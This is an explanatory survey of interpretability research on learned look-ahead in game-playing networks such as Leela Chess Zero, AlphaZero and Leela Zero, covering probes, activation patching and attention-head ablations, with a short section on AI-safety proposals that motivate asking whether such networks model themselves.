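# Learned look-ahead in game-playing networks, and whether it involves a model of the self

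## Game-playing networks, probes and what counts as look-ahead

A trained neural network has learned look-ahead if it uses information about later moves to choose its present one. Nobody programs this in. If a network has it, it arose because it helped the network score well in training, and researchers can find it only by examining the network's internal numbers. They have looked for it mainly in networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, where anyone can check the right later moves. This research has also raised the more philosophical question of whether a network that represents moves it is going to make thereby represents itself.

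*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses one chess position as its running example. It is White's turn, and the only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then moves the rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. On its own, the knight move gives away a piece. It is right only because of the rook move, which is the third move of the line, counting each side's turn as one move. Chess players call the best sequence of moves for both sides the principal variation.

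The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. It takes the board as input, carries out a fixed series of calculations and outputs a probability for each legal move. One such run is called a forward pass, and a single pass is enough for the network to give the knight move the highest probability, without a separate program trying out moves. The same output could arise in two ways. The network may have computed that the rook will mate on h4 and raised the probability of the knight move for that reason, or it may have learned a large number of patterns in training, one of which amounts to "giving up a knight beside a hemmed-in king tends to win when a rook can swing across".

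### The network and the search program

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, set the template for Leela. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, its network has parameters $\theta$ and turns a position $s$ into two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ lists a probability for every move, and the part of the network that produces it is called the policy network. The value $v$ is a single number predicting the game's result, from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). Leela's value output instead gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

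In normal play AlphaZero chooses moves using a separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the network's most probable move. The program runs the network on about 80,000 chess positions a second. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path through a tree of possible continuations. At every step it favours moves with few visits so far, a high policy probability and a high average value. When it reaches a position new to the tree, it runs the network on that position and adds the resulting value to the averages of the moves that led there. After the simulations, the program chooses its move by the visit counts at the top of the tree. In the knight position, some simulation would soon follow the knight, pawn and rook moves to checkmate. The knight move's average would rise, and later simulations would visit it more often. This is also look-ahead,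 but it happens outside the network, in a tree that stores the rook move as an explicit entry anyone can print out.

Training ties the network to the search. AlphaZero plays against itself and records, for each position, the search's distribution over moves $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the final result $z$. It then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

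The term $(z-v)^2$ penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The term $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$ is smallest when the policy matches the search's distribution, and $c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ keeps the parameters small. Suppose 480 of a search's 600 visits go to the knight move. The loss then pushes the network to give that move a probability of 0.8 in one forward pass. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which supply new targets.

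Leela follows the same scheme. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes its policy as learning from the search's visit counts and its value as learning from the outcomes of games. The network that Jenner and colleagues examined learned from searches guided by an earlier network, so its objective was much the same. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Leela's newer architecture, calls this process distillation. A player aided by search produces strong games, and a network then learns to imitate that player's choices.

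The training target therefore records the results of the search but not the steps that produced them. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) note in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that a forward pass gives the network's distilled approximation of the search without running the search itself. They add that visit counts are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player without search, and that the training positions come from games between players who had it. Internal look-ahead would help a network imitate a search, but imitation doesn't show that the network looks ahead, since a good enough stock of patterns would achieve the same low loss.

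Researchers can easily measure how much the external program contributes by switching it off. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) held a tournament between versions of AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. Monroe and colleagues later tested a newer Leela network on a scale anchored to the same reference player. The figures are Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

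| Network | Policy alone | Value alone | With tree search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, newer network (Monroe and colleagues) | 2374 | 2466 | – |

The label "value alone" is slightly misleading, because the program still looks one move ahead outside the network. It tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position and plays the move that scores best. Only the policy column shows play from a single forward pass. Tree search greatly strengthens both policies, adding 693 points to AlphaZero's and 566 to Leela's, but the newer Leela policy without search comes within 100 points of the older AlphaZero with search.

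Some papers describe such searchless networks as playing at grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues think the evidence is too weak for that label, because the best network of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2895 against humans in online blitz but 2299 in the engine tournament, and nobody has tested such networks at classical time controls. The label hardly matters here, since whatever produces the strength in the policy column has to lie inside the network.

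### Reading and changing activations

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in numbers from the one before and passes on new ones, called activations. The Leela network studied by Jenner and colleagues is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with 15 layers. It processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a word, so after every layer each square has its own list of 768 numbers. A researcher can therefore examine the network's activations at h4 after layer 10. Squares exchange information through attention heads, of which this network has 360. Each head assigns every pair of squares a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other.

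A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train, once the network is finished, to read a chosen quantity off its activations. Write $g$ for the activations and $k$ for one of the possible answers. The probe computes a score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g + b_k, \qquad P(k) = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Training a probe sets only the weights $w_k$ and the constants $b_k$ (some probes omit $b_k$) and leaves the network unchanged. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies such probes to an agent that plays Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. One probe takes the 32 activations at a single square and predicts which way the next box to leave that square will go (up, down, left or right) or that no box will ever leave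 it. It has 32 weights for each of the five answers, or 160 in total.

A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't computed the answer, because the probe may be able to work it out from the board. Researchers therefore compare it with a baseline probe, the same classifier trained on the raw input or on an untrained network. If the Sokoban probe did as well on the bare grid as on the agent's activations, its success would be no evidence about the agent. In chess puzzles, a slightly more elaborate probe for the third move reached 92% accuracy on Leela and 15% on a copy with random parameters. Even a large gap like this shows only that the information is present in the network. Later layers may never use it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of these methods.

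To find out what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In activation patching they run it on one input, replace a chosen activation with its value from another run, and let the rest of the calculation proceed. If $M$ is some measure of the output, such as the score of the right move, the effect of patching a component $S$ on input $x$ is

$$M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

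where $\tilde h$ is the borrowed value. Take the knight position, and a copy of it in which one altered piece spoils the mate. Run the network on the true position, but insert at h4 the activations from the spoiled copy: if the probability of the knight move collapses, something stored at h4 was holding it up.

Jenner and colleagues measure such effects in log odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0. Subtracting 1.88 reduces the odds from 1 to $e^{-1.88}$, or about 0.15, which is a probability of 13%. The same subtraction reduces a probability of 90% to about 58%. The scale is convenient because a given change in log odds multiplies the odds by the same factor, however confident the network was to begin with.

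Ablation is a blunter method, which sets an activation, a connection or an attention weight to zero and measures how much this impairs the network. In the knight position, one could zero the single attention weight that carries information from h4 to g6. If the knight move then loses most of its probability, while zeroing other weights in the same head has little effect, that connection mattered in particular. The comparison is necessary because deleting parts of a network can impair it for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

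Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of removing something from them. The researcher picks a vector $v$ that stands for some content and multiplies it by a strength $\alpha$, so that the activations $h$ become $h + \alpha v$. A probe's own weights can serve as the vector. In Sokoban, one might add the weights for "left" at a box's square and watch whether the agent pushes the box left when it would otherwise have pushed it up. If it does, that is evidence that the vector influences behaviour. But Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can disturb several things at once, so the result falls short of an explanation.

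### Look-ahead, search, planning and the rival explanation

These tools can give the terms testable meanings. A network looks ahead if it internally represents later moves and that representation causally affects its choice of the present move. If a probe could read "rook to h4" from Leela's activations, but erasing that information did not change Leela's choice of a knight move now, Leela would be representing a later move without looking ahead in this sense.

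Search requires more than look-ahead, because the network has to compare several lines of play. A network could represent the single line of knight, pawn and rook moves, and favour the knight move because of it, without considering a quieter alternative. Jenner and colleagues draw this distinction and claim evidence only for look-ahead along a single line.

Planning has meant many things in the study of learning agents. An older usage reserves it for agents with an explicit world model, a component that predicts the next state of the environment. DeepMind's MuZero is the standard example, since it runs a tree search over a model that it has learned. The Sokoban agent has no such component. It is a DRC agent (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network with a memory that it updates several times before each action. Bush and colleagues therefore dropped the demand for an explicit model and took a plan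 to be a sequence of possible future actions. On their account an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence what it does.

Each condition needs its own evidence. Probes can show that plans exist in the activations. Evaluation is harder to detect, and Bush and colleagues look for cases where the agent drops or repairs a bad plan. They also intervene on the plan to test whether the behaviour changes with it, which would show influence. Evaluation separates planning from bare look-ahead, and an agent could satisfy that condition by revising a single plan, without comparing several.

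The rival explanation is that a strong network doesn't need look-ahead. Many regularities in chess are visible in the current position alone. For instance, a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, has a recognisable shape and is often a good move. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that networks of this general type tend to add up many shallow calculations, as one would expect if they relied on a collection of rules based on such patterns.

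Outright memorisation of positions does not explain how the largest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues solved 95.4% of their 10,000 test puzzles, since only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a board in the training data. They conclude that an approximate version of the search-based evaluation by Stockfish, the engine that supplied their training labels, can be distilled into a network. But because their evidence concerns only the network's answers, it does not show whether the network reaches them by anything like the steps of a search. The network could still be relying on stored patterns.

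The two explanations are also less distinct than their names suggest. A pattern that includes the condition "a rook can reach h4 and the king will have no escape" comes close to representing the rook move. The definition of look-ahead adds the specific prediction that some state between input and output represents the later move, and that changing this state changes the earlier move. A network need not work the same way in every position. Human players look ahead in sharp positions and rely on intuition in quiet ones. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were hard for a weaker network, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

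### Why anyone asks about a self-model

The question about the self comes from proposals to make AI safer by confining strong problem solvers to a closed domain. One of these, STEM AI, described in Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), would train a system only on science and mathematics and check that it is not thinking about anything outside that sandbox. Hubinger cites "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), in which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant worry about systems that model people. Steven Byrnes applies a similar idea to the system itself in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a post he labels preliminary brainstorming. He proposes a system whose model of the world contains no concept of "me" and argues that it would be safe to operate. One commenter agreed that it would probably be safe but could not see how anyone would tell in advance whether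 a given system was self-unaware. Chess is a highly closed domain, and researchers can probe and intervene on chess networks, so these networks are a reasonable place to find out what such a check would involve.

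## What concept probes found in AlphaZero and in related networks for Hex and Go

The first researchers to probe AlphaZero-style networks wanted to know whether networks trained through self-play had learned the concepts human players use, such as material, king safety or a threat to capture. They were not looking for future moves, but a few of the concepts they tested refer to moves not yet made, and the work on look-ahead grew out of these studies.

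### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested the widest range of concepts. They define a concept as a function $c$ that assigns a number to every chess position. The number can be a quantity, such as one side's advantage in material, or 1 for yes and 0 for no. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a version of the chess engine that scored positions with a formula written by people. These concepts include the total score and the formula's separate terms, such as mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves, including whether a side still has both bishops and whether the player is in check. Almost all the labels can be calculated from the board, so nobody had to annotate positions by hand. The positions came from ChessBase, a large archive of recorded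 games.

After each of its layers, AlphaZero's network holds 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 in all. A probe with that many inputs has plenty of room to work a concept out for itself, so the researchers made it pay for every weight it used. For a concept with value $c_i$ in position $i$, and activations $z_i$ at the chosen layer, the probe minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w^{\top} z_i + b - c_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

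The first term is the average squared error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, which drives most of them to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the network to detect the concept. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used a logistic version of the probe. They fitted probes for each concept at each layer, on snapshots of the network saved at different points in training, and compared the results with probes on the raw input and with random controls. The results for each concept form a surface showing how readable the concept is at each layer and stage of training.

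For quantities, $r^2$ measures how well a probe predicts. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's total score, $r^2$ rose above 0.75 after ten layers of the trained network. Many concepts were barely readable at the start of training and became much easier to read at around 32,000 steps, early in a run of about a million.

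McGrath and colleagues found a similar development in the value output. When they approximated it by a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, the weights settled near the piece values taught to beginners. Material predicted the value output well from early in training, and mobility and king safety became important later. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared the play of successive snapshots of the network and described much the same order.

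Some concepts became less readable again in the last layers. This drop doesn't show that the concepts were unimportant, because these layers produce move probabilities and needn't preserve every quantity used to compute them. Concepts about pawns were hard to predict, but the reason is unclear. The network could represent pawns in a way that a sparse linear probe can't read, or it could have a good notion of pawn structure that differs from Stockfish's formula.

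The researchers also qualify their positive results. Chess concepts are correlated, so a probe for one may be detecting another. A probe's performance also depends on how complex its designer allows it to be. The researchers also acknowledge that the network may not use a concept even if a probe can detect it.

### Labels that refer to future moves or to the player

Four kinds of label in the study concern moves that are still to come.

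| Label | What it records | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `has_mate_threat` | whether the opposing side could give checkmate in one move | the rules, applied to the board |
| `can_capture_queen` | whether one side can take the other's queen | the rules, applied to the board |
| `capture_possible_on_sq` | whether a capture is possible on a given square | the rules, applied to the board |
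| `capture_happens_next_move` | whether the next move is a capture | the move in the recorded game |

The mate-threat result could reflect either look-ahead or pattern recognition. McGrath and colleagues took it as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead, and a mate threat is by definition a fact about a possible next move. But it is also a fact about the present board. For example, a queen can reach a square next to the king, another piece guards that square, and the king has nowhere to go. A network could recognise this pattern without representing the mating move as a move. The label doesn't help decide between the two explanations because it records only whether a mating move exists, so two positions with mates on opposite sides of the board both get a 1.

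The label for a capture on the next move is the only one in the table that depends on what somebody actually played. But that player was usually a human, and the label concerns the same decision AlphaZero faces in that position. A probe that predicts it could be detecting the network's current preference for a capture, which the policy output has to contain anyway. In the previous section's position, where a knight sacrifice works because a rook will mate on h4, a test for look-ahead would need a label for the rook move, and the study has no labels of that kind.

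Many of the concepts also come in two versions, one for the player and one for the opponent. "Mine" means belonging to the side to move, whose pieces AlphaZero's input already lists separately from the other side's. A probe for "my material" therefore reads a fact about the board from one side's point of view. None of the 209 concepts is about AlphaZero's own traits as a player, such as which moves it tends to prefer or which positions it misjudges.

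The researchers also looked for structure without choosing concepts beforehand. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of activations $Z$ by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

$$Z \approx \Omega F, \qquad \Omega \ge 0,\; F \ge 0$$

Each row of $F$ is a pattern across the network's channels, and $\Omega$ gives the strength of each pattern on each square. A researcher can plot these strengths on a chessboard and try to work out what each pattern tracks. Some patterns tracked possible moves, both the player's own and the opponent's. This is the closest the study came to finding future moves in the network, because the researchers had not designed the method to look for them.

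However, these patterns show where pieces could go, and a network that assigns a probability to every legal move needs that information whether or not it looks ahead. To test whether the patterns also predict which of those moves will happen, the researchers would have had to compare them with AlphaZero's own expected line of play, and change the activations to see whether the chosen move changed. They did neither, and they presented this part of the work as preliminary.

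### Concept vectors from better and worse lines

A later project on AlphaZero, first released in 2023, came closer to studying sequences of moves. The researchers wanted to find chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack, and to teach it to strong players. A list of human concepts would not contain that knowledge, so they took their examples from AlphaZero's tree search.

They started from positions in which a late version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker one chose different moves. In each, the search supplied a better continuation, which it preferred, and worse ones, which it had examined and rated lower or visited less. The researchers ran the network on every position along these lines and recorded the activations. They then looked for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

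$$v^{\top} z_t^{+} > v^{\top} z_t^{-} \qquad \text{for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ holds the activations after $t$ moves of the better line and $z_t^{-}$ those after $t$ moves of a worse one. Such a vector points towards something that the positions of the better line have in common and the alternatives lack.

Most directions that satisfy these inequalities will not be useful, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of the network on positions where the concept was strongly present. They kept the concept if that version then agreed more often with the final AlphaZero on other positions of the same kind. To test for novelty, they built one set of basis vectors from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and another from its activations on human games. A concept counted as new if the first set reconstructed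 the concept's vector better than the second.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and lines for some of these positions, then attempted new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. With so few players, practice may account for part of the gain, but the result suggests that the vectors correspond to something a strong player could learn from examples.

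The researchers fitted this kind of vector to a sequence of moves from the search program, and they showed the network each position in turn. The vector therefore doesn't by itself show that the network had a plan. Applied to the knight sacrifice, the method would run the network on the position after the knight move, again after the pawn takes the knight, and again after the rook reaches h4. In the last position, the rook is already on h4, so a trace of it in the activations would be unsurprising. To find a plan, a researcher would have to run the network only on the position before the knight moves and recover the rook move from its activations.

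A concept vector is also the same direction across many positions. It might represent an idea such as "give up material to shut in the king", which could help the network choose the knight move without encoding the moves that follow. So the project gives evidence of strategic ideas that favour good continuations, but the moves in those continuations could exist only in the search tree.

### Hex, and the vocabulary of Go players

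In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. In *Evaluation beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style player on a 9×9 board, using nine concepts from Hex strategy. One is the bridge, in which two stones of one colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can still connect the stones by filling the other.

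The researchers trained linear probes for each concept and measured their selectivity, which is how much better a probe does on the real labels than on arbitrary control labels. If a probe learns arbitrary labels just as well, its accuracy reflects its own capacity rather than what the network represents. The researchers also built behavioural tests from positions in which a player who understands the concept should respond in a particular way.

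Using both methods, Lovering and colleagues found that concepts about short-term play near the end of the game were easiest to read in the network's final layers, and concepts about long-term play in its middle layers. During training, the player with tree search began to behave in accordance with a concept before the network encoded it, as one would expect, since the network learns from the search.

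A probe that detects the bridge does not show that the network represents future moves. The bridge's value lies entirely in a reply the player hasn't yet made, but the probe only has to detect whether the pattern is on the board. It could do so perfectly if the network had learned that two stones in this arrangement count as connected and had never represented the reply. Similarly, "long-term" describes how a concept matters in the game, and the researchers did not show that the layers carrying such concepts contain any particular later move.

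Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected about 10,000 Go games in which volunteers had commented on the moves. The 9,524 games on full-size boards yielded 458,182 comments. They then trained probes to predict, from a network's activations on a position, which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment on it. They probed ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, and a second network trained to imitate recorded games.

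Their measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe scores a random position whose comment contains the word higher than a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The 30 terms averaged 0.68 on the imitation network and 0.70 on ELF OpenGo. "Pincer", an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, reached 0.91 on both. "Atari", a threat to capture on the next move, reached 0.69 and 0.73. "Force", for a move that demands an immediate answer, got only 0.58, perhaps mainly because people also use the word in ordinary senses.

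Comments are noisy labels because annotators often leave out what both players can see. When Tomlin and colleagues used fixed rules to detect walls, eyes, cuts and ladders directly on the board, the averages rose to 0.96 and 0.98. These patterns were most readable in early layers, and the terms from the comments in later ones. The researchers suggest that the later layers hold more abstract features. As with mate threats in chess, though, a probe for "atari" would only have to detect that a capture is threatened. No one tested whether it could also identify where the capture would take place or whether the player would carry it out.

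### Ladders in Leela Zero

Go also has a pattern, called a ladder, that seems to require calculation. The attacker threatens to capture a group of stones, the defender extends the group to escape, and the attacker threatens it again from the other side. Every reply is forced, and the stones zigzag diagonally across the board, sometimes for dozens of moves, until the defender reaches the edge and loses the group. If one of the defender's stones already lies in the path, the group can connect to this "ladder breaker" and escape. A beginner can work out whether the group will escape by tracing the zigzag with a finger.

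Leela Zero, an open-source Go program distinct from Leela Chess Zero, receives no special information about ladders. Its largest network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, where a channel holds one number for every point on the board. In 2023, researchers tested this network without tree search on 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether a breaker was present. The geometric mean probability it gave to the move that continues the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. So the network can distinguish working ladders from broken ones in a single forward pass, at least in simple cases.

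The researchers then used activation patching to find where this judgement arises. They patched activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the clear board, and expressed the effect as a share of the gap between the two:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{clear}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{clear}}}$$

Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. Based on the averages above, that would lower the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

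But channel 118 seems to register only that a stone lies in a certain direction. When the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, while the channel stayed almost the same. Other parts of the network must therefore detect whether there is a ladder for the stone to break. Ladders running in other directions appear to have their own indicators.

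Information in this network can spread at most two points per layer, so in one of the test positions, information about the breaker needed at least four layers to reach the start of the ladder. The channel distinguished the two boards by about the fourth layer. That left few layers for playing the ladder out move by move, although a signal that spreads diagonally could in principle follow the ladder's path as it travels. The researchers could not fully explain how the channel gets its value. They identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute to it, but together these accounted for an effect of only 31.5%, compared with 79.9% for the channel itself.

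The network was also much less accurate on ladders that started out shorter or longer than those in the test set. The researchers attributed this to training, since strong players rarely play ladders out and the network would have encountered few long ones. A procedure that followed the zigzag move by move would probably handle unfamiliar starting lengths better. The patching shows that Leela Zero represents something that decides the outcome of a ladder and uses it. It is still unknown whether the network represents the ladder's tenth or twentieth move.

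### A concept that can be read but may not be used

A probe can succeed on a concept that the network presumably has no use for. In their study of Go comments, Tomlin and colleagues included 60 control words with no special meaning in Go, and one of them, "opponents", was easier to predict than "atari", at 0.85 on the imitation network and 0.89 on ELF OpenGo. The word probably tends to occur in comments on certain kinds of position, and the networks do encode features of those positions. A probe for a mate threat or a bridge could likewise succeed by reading something correlated with the concept.

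Even after training, the Hex player also did not always play in line with the concept of a dead cell, an empty cell that can no longer affect who wins. It filled dead cells in 25% of the tests, wasting those stones. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* reports no causal experiments on whether the player uses the concepts its network encodes. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* later applied concept probing to Stockfish's neural network, but a successful probe there does not show whether the engine uses the concept either.

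The ladder experiment would test look-ahead only if researchers altered information about one particular later move, such as the rook going to h4. The first causal tests on Leela Chess Zero tried to do this.

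## The first evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues looked for information about particular later moves inside Leela's network and checked whether the network's choice of move depended on it. They guessed where to look from how the network scores a move, which uses only the final activations at the source square, which the piece leaves, and the target square, where it lands. If the network handles later moves in a similar way, information about the rook's move from d4 to h4 should be stored at d4 or h4 before the knight has moved.

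### The network and the puzzles

The 15-layer network has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers used it without tree search. A slightly smaller Leela network, also playing without search, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is well above most amateurs but below the best human players.

Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game as input. The experiments altered positions, and each altered position would have needed a matching history. The researchers therefore trained the network a little further, until it played equally well from the current position alone.

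They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning move and comes with its principal variation. Many are easy to solve by pattern recognition, so the researchers used a second, much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, to remove them. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- the weak network gave none of the player's moves in the principal variation more than 10%;
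- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the weak network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. The first condition selects positions where simple patterns are likely to fail. With the second, the researchers know which line to look for, since Leela could be representing any of many wrong continuations in a puzzle it fails. The third makes the reply predictable. If Black had two good answers to the knight sacrifice, White's next move would depend on Black's choice, and there would be no single third move to find.

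### Replacing the activations at one square

Activation patching needs a second position, and the choice of that position determines what the method can detect. According to the post announcing the work, when Jenner and colleagues took activations from a randomly chosen puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important. They needed to change the original position slightly, in a way that ruins the winning move for a reason the weak network misses.

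For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidate positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the winning move dropped below 10% while the weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It also rejected changes that clearly improved the player's position, because these often replace the old best move just by creating a better one, such as taking a free queen. It then chose the remaining candidate that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

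In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6. The black king stands on h8. When Black's h-pawn captures the knight on g6, it leaves the h-file, which lets White's rook give check from h4. Anything on h6 would block that check, and White would have lost the knight for nothing.

The researchers then ran Leela on the true position and replaced the activations at one square, after one layer, with those from the altered position. They repeated this for every square and layer. In the early layers of the knight puzzle, the replacement matters most at h6, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers it matters most at g6, where the network reads off the score of the knight move. In the middle layers it matters most at h4. The architecture doesn't require this, since any square can attend to any other and the information about h6 could have gone straight to g6.

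The same pattern appears in the averages over all the puzzles. After layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, averages only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison is strict because it picks the most influential of the 61 squares after measuring their effects, whereas the puzzle's solution fixes the third-move square in advance.

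The size of the effect varies between puzzles, though. In *38.3*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the effect is often large where it occurs, with a probability of 50% or 60% falling to about 10% or less, but that some puzzles show almost no effect even after the filtering. The team examined some of these by hand and could often explain the missing effect, but Jenner accepted that such explanations might not convince readers.

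### The connection from h4 to g6

If information at h4 affects the score of a knight move to g6, some component of the network must carry it from h4 to g6. To find it, the researchers patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

For each position, a head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. In L12H12, the weight that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square is often large, and in 29.8% of puzzles it is the largest of all 4,096. In the knight puzzle, this is the connection from h4 to g6. The paper describes it as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one, although this all happens within a single forward pass.

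The researchers then set only this weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the head together had a much smaller effect. The head's layer also fits the patching results, in which the most important square is the third-move square around layers 10 and 11 and the first-move square after layer 12.

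However, the loss was smaller than 1.5 in the large majority of puzzles, so L12H12 can only be part of the explanation. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads also carry information from later moves to earlier ones.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

To judge whether a rook on h4 would be useful, a player has to consider what it would attack from there. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that could help with this. In some, each square attends mainly to the squares a knight's move away, and in others to those a bishop or a rook could reach. They inspected attention patterns by hand and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers.

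They tested these heads by blocking information from leaving the third move's target square. If the third move was a rook move, they zeroed every weight in the rook heads that carried information out of that square, except the one to the rook's source square, so that the network could still represent the move. In the knight puzzle, this would cut 63 connections out of h4 in each of the 29 rook heads, leaving only the one to d4. The network should then be less able to work out that a rook on h4 gives mate.

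The experiment used puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, so that there would be later consequences to work out. The knight puzzle's line is too short for this, and it serves only to illustrate the method. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the ablation reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Cutting the same square's connections in the heads for other pieces, or cutting a random square's connections, had little effect.

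These controls make it unlikely that the ablation merely damages the network in a general way, but they don't show that the heads serve only to examine future moves. A rook head also carries information about what rooks attack and defend now, and the researchers expect these heads to have many such simpler uses. The result shows that the choice of first move depends on what the third-move piece could do from its target square, but the network might use that information as part of a stored pattern. For example, a network that had learned the pattern "a rook can reach h4 and would give check along an open file" would need the same connections.

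### A probe built like an attention head

Patching and ablation show that the third-move square matters, but not that its activations identify the third move. For that, the researchers trained a probe, and they modelled it on L12H12. A standard attention head decides how much one square takes in from another by comparing their activations. Write $h_i$ for the list of 768 activations at square $i$ and $t_j$ for the target square of the $j$-th move. The head's score for the connection from the third-move square to the first-move square is

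$$(W_K h_{t_3})^{\top}(W_Q h_{t_1})$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices that compress each list to 32 numbers. The score is high when the two compressed lists match. Since L12H12 often gives its largest weight to exactly this pair of squares, a score of this form may be enough to pick out the third-move square. The researchers could have used the head's own score as a predictor, but training did not optimise the head for that task. They therefore kept the form and learned new matrices, $U$ and $V$:

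$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Here $y$ runs over the 64 squares, $c$ is a learned constant, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the linear probe described earlier. The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in the activations of each of the two squares separately. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then predicts the source square $s_3$ from the target:

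$$P(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U'^{\top} V' h_{t_3} + c'\big)$$

In the knight puzzle, the first probe starts from g6, which anyone can read from Leela's output. It compares the activations at g6 with those at every square and should score h4 highest. The second probe does the same from h4 and should score d4 highest. Together, these two squares would identify the rook move, even though Leela's only input is the position before the knight moves.

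The researchers trained separate probes for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The first probe reached the 92% accuracy mentioned earlier when predicting the target square after layer 12. The 15% accuracy on the untrained copy is still well above the 1.6% expected from picking a square at random, presumably because even an untrained network passes on information about the board that the probe can use.

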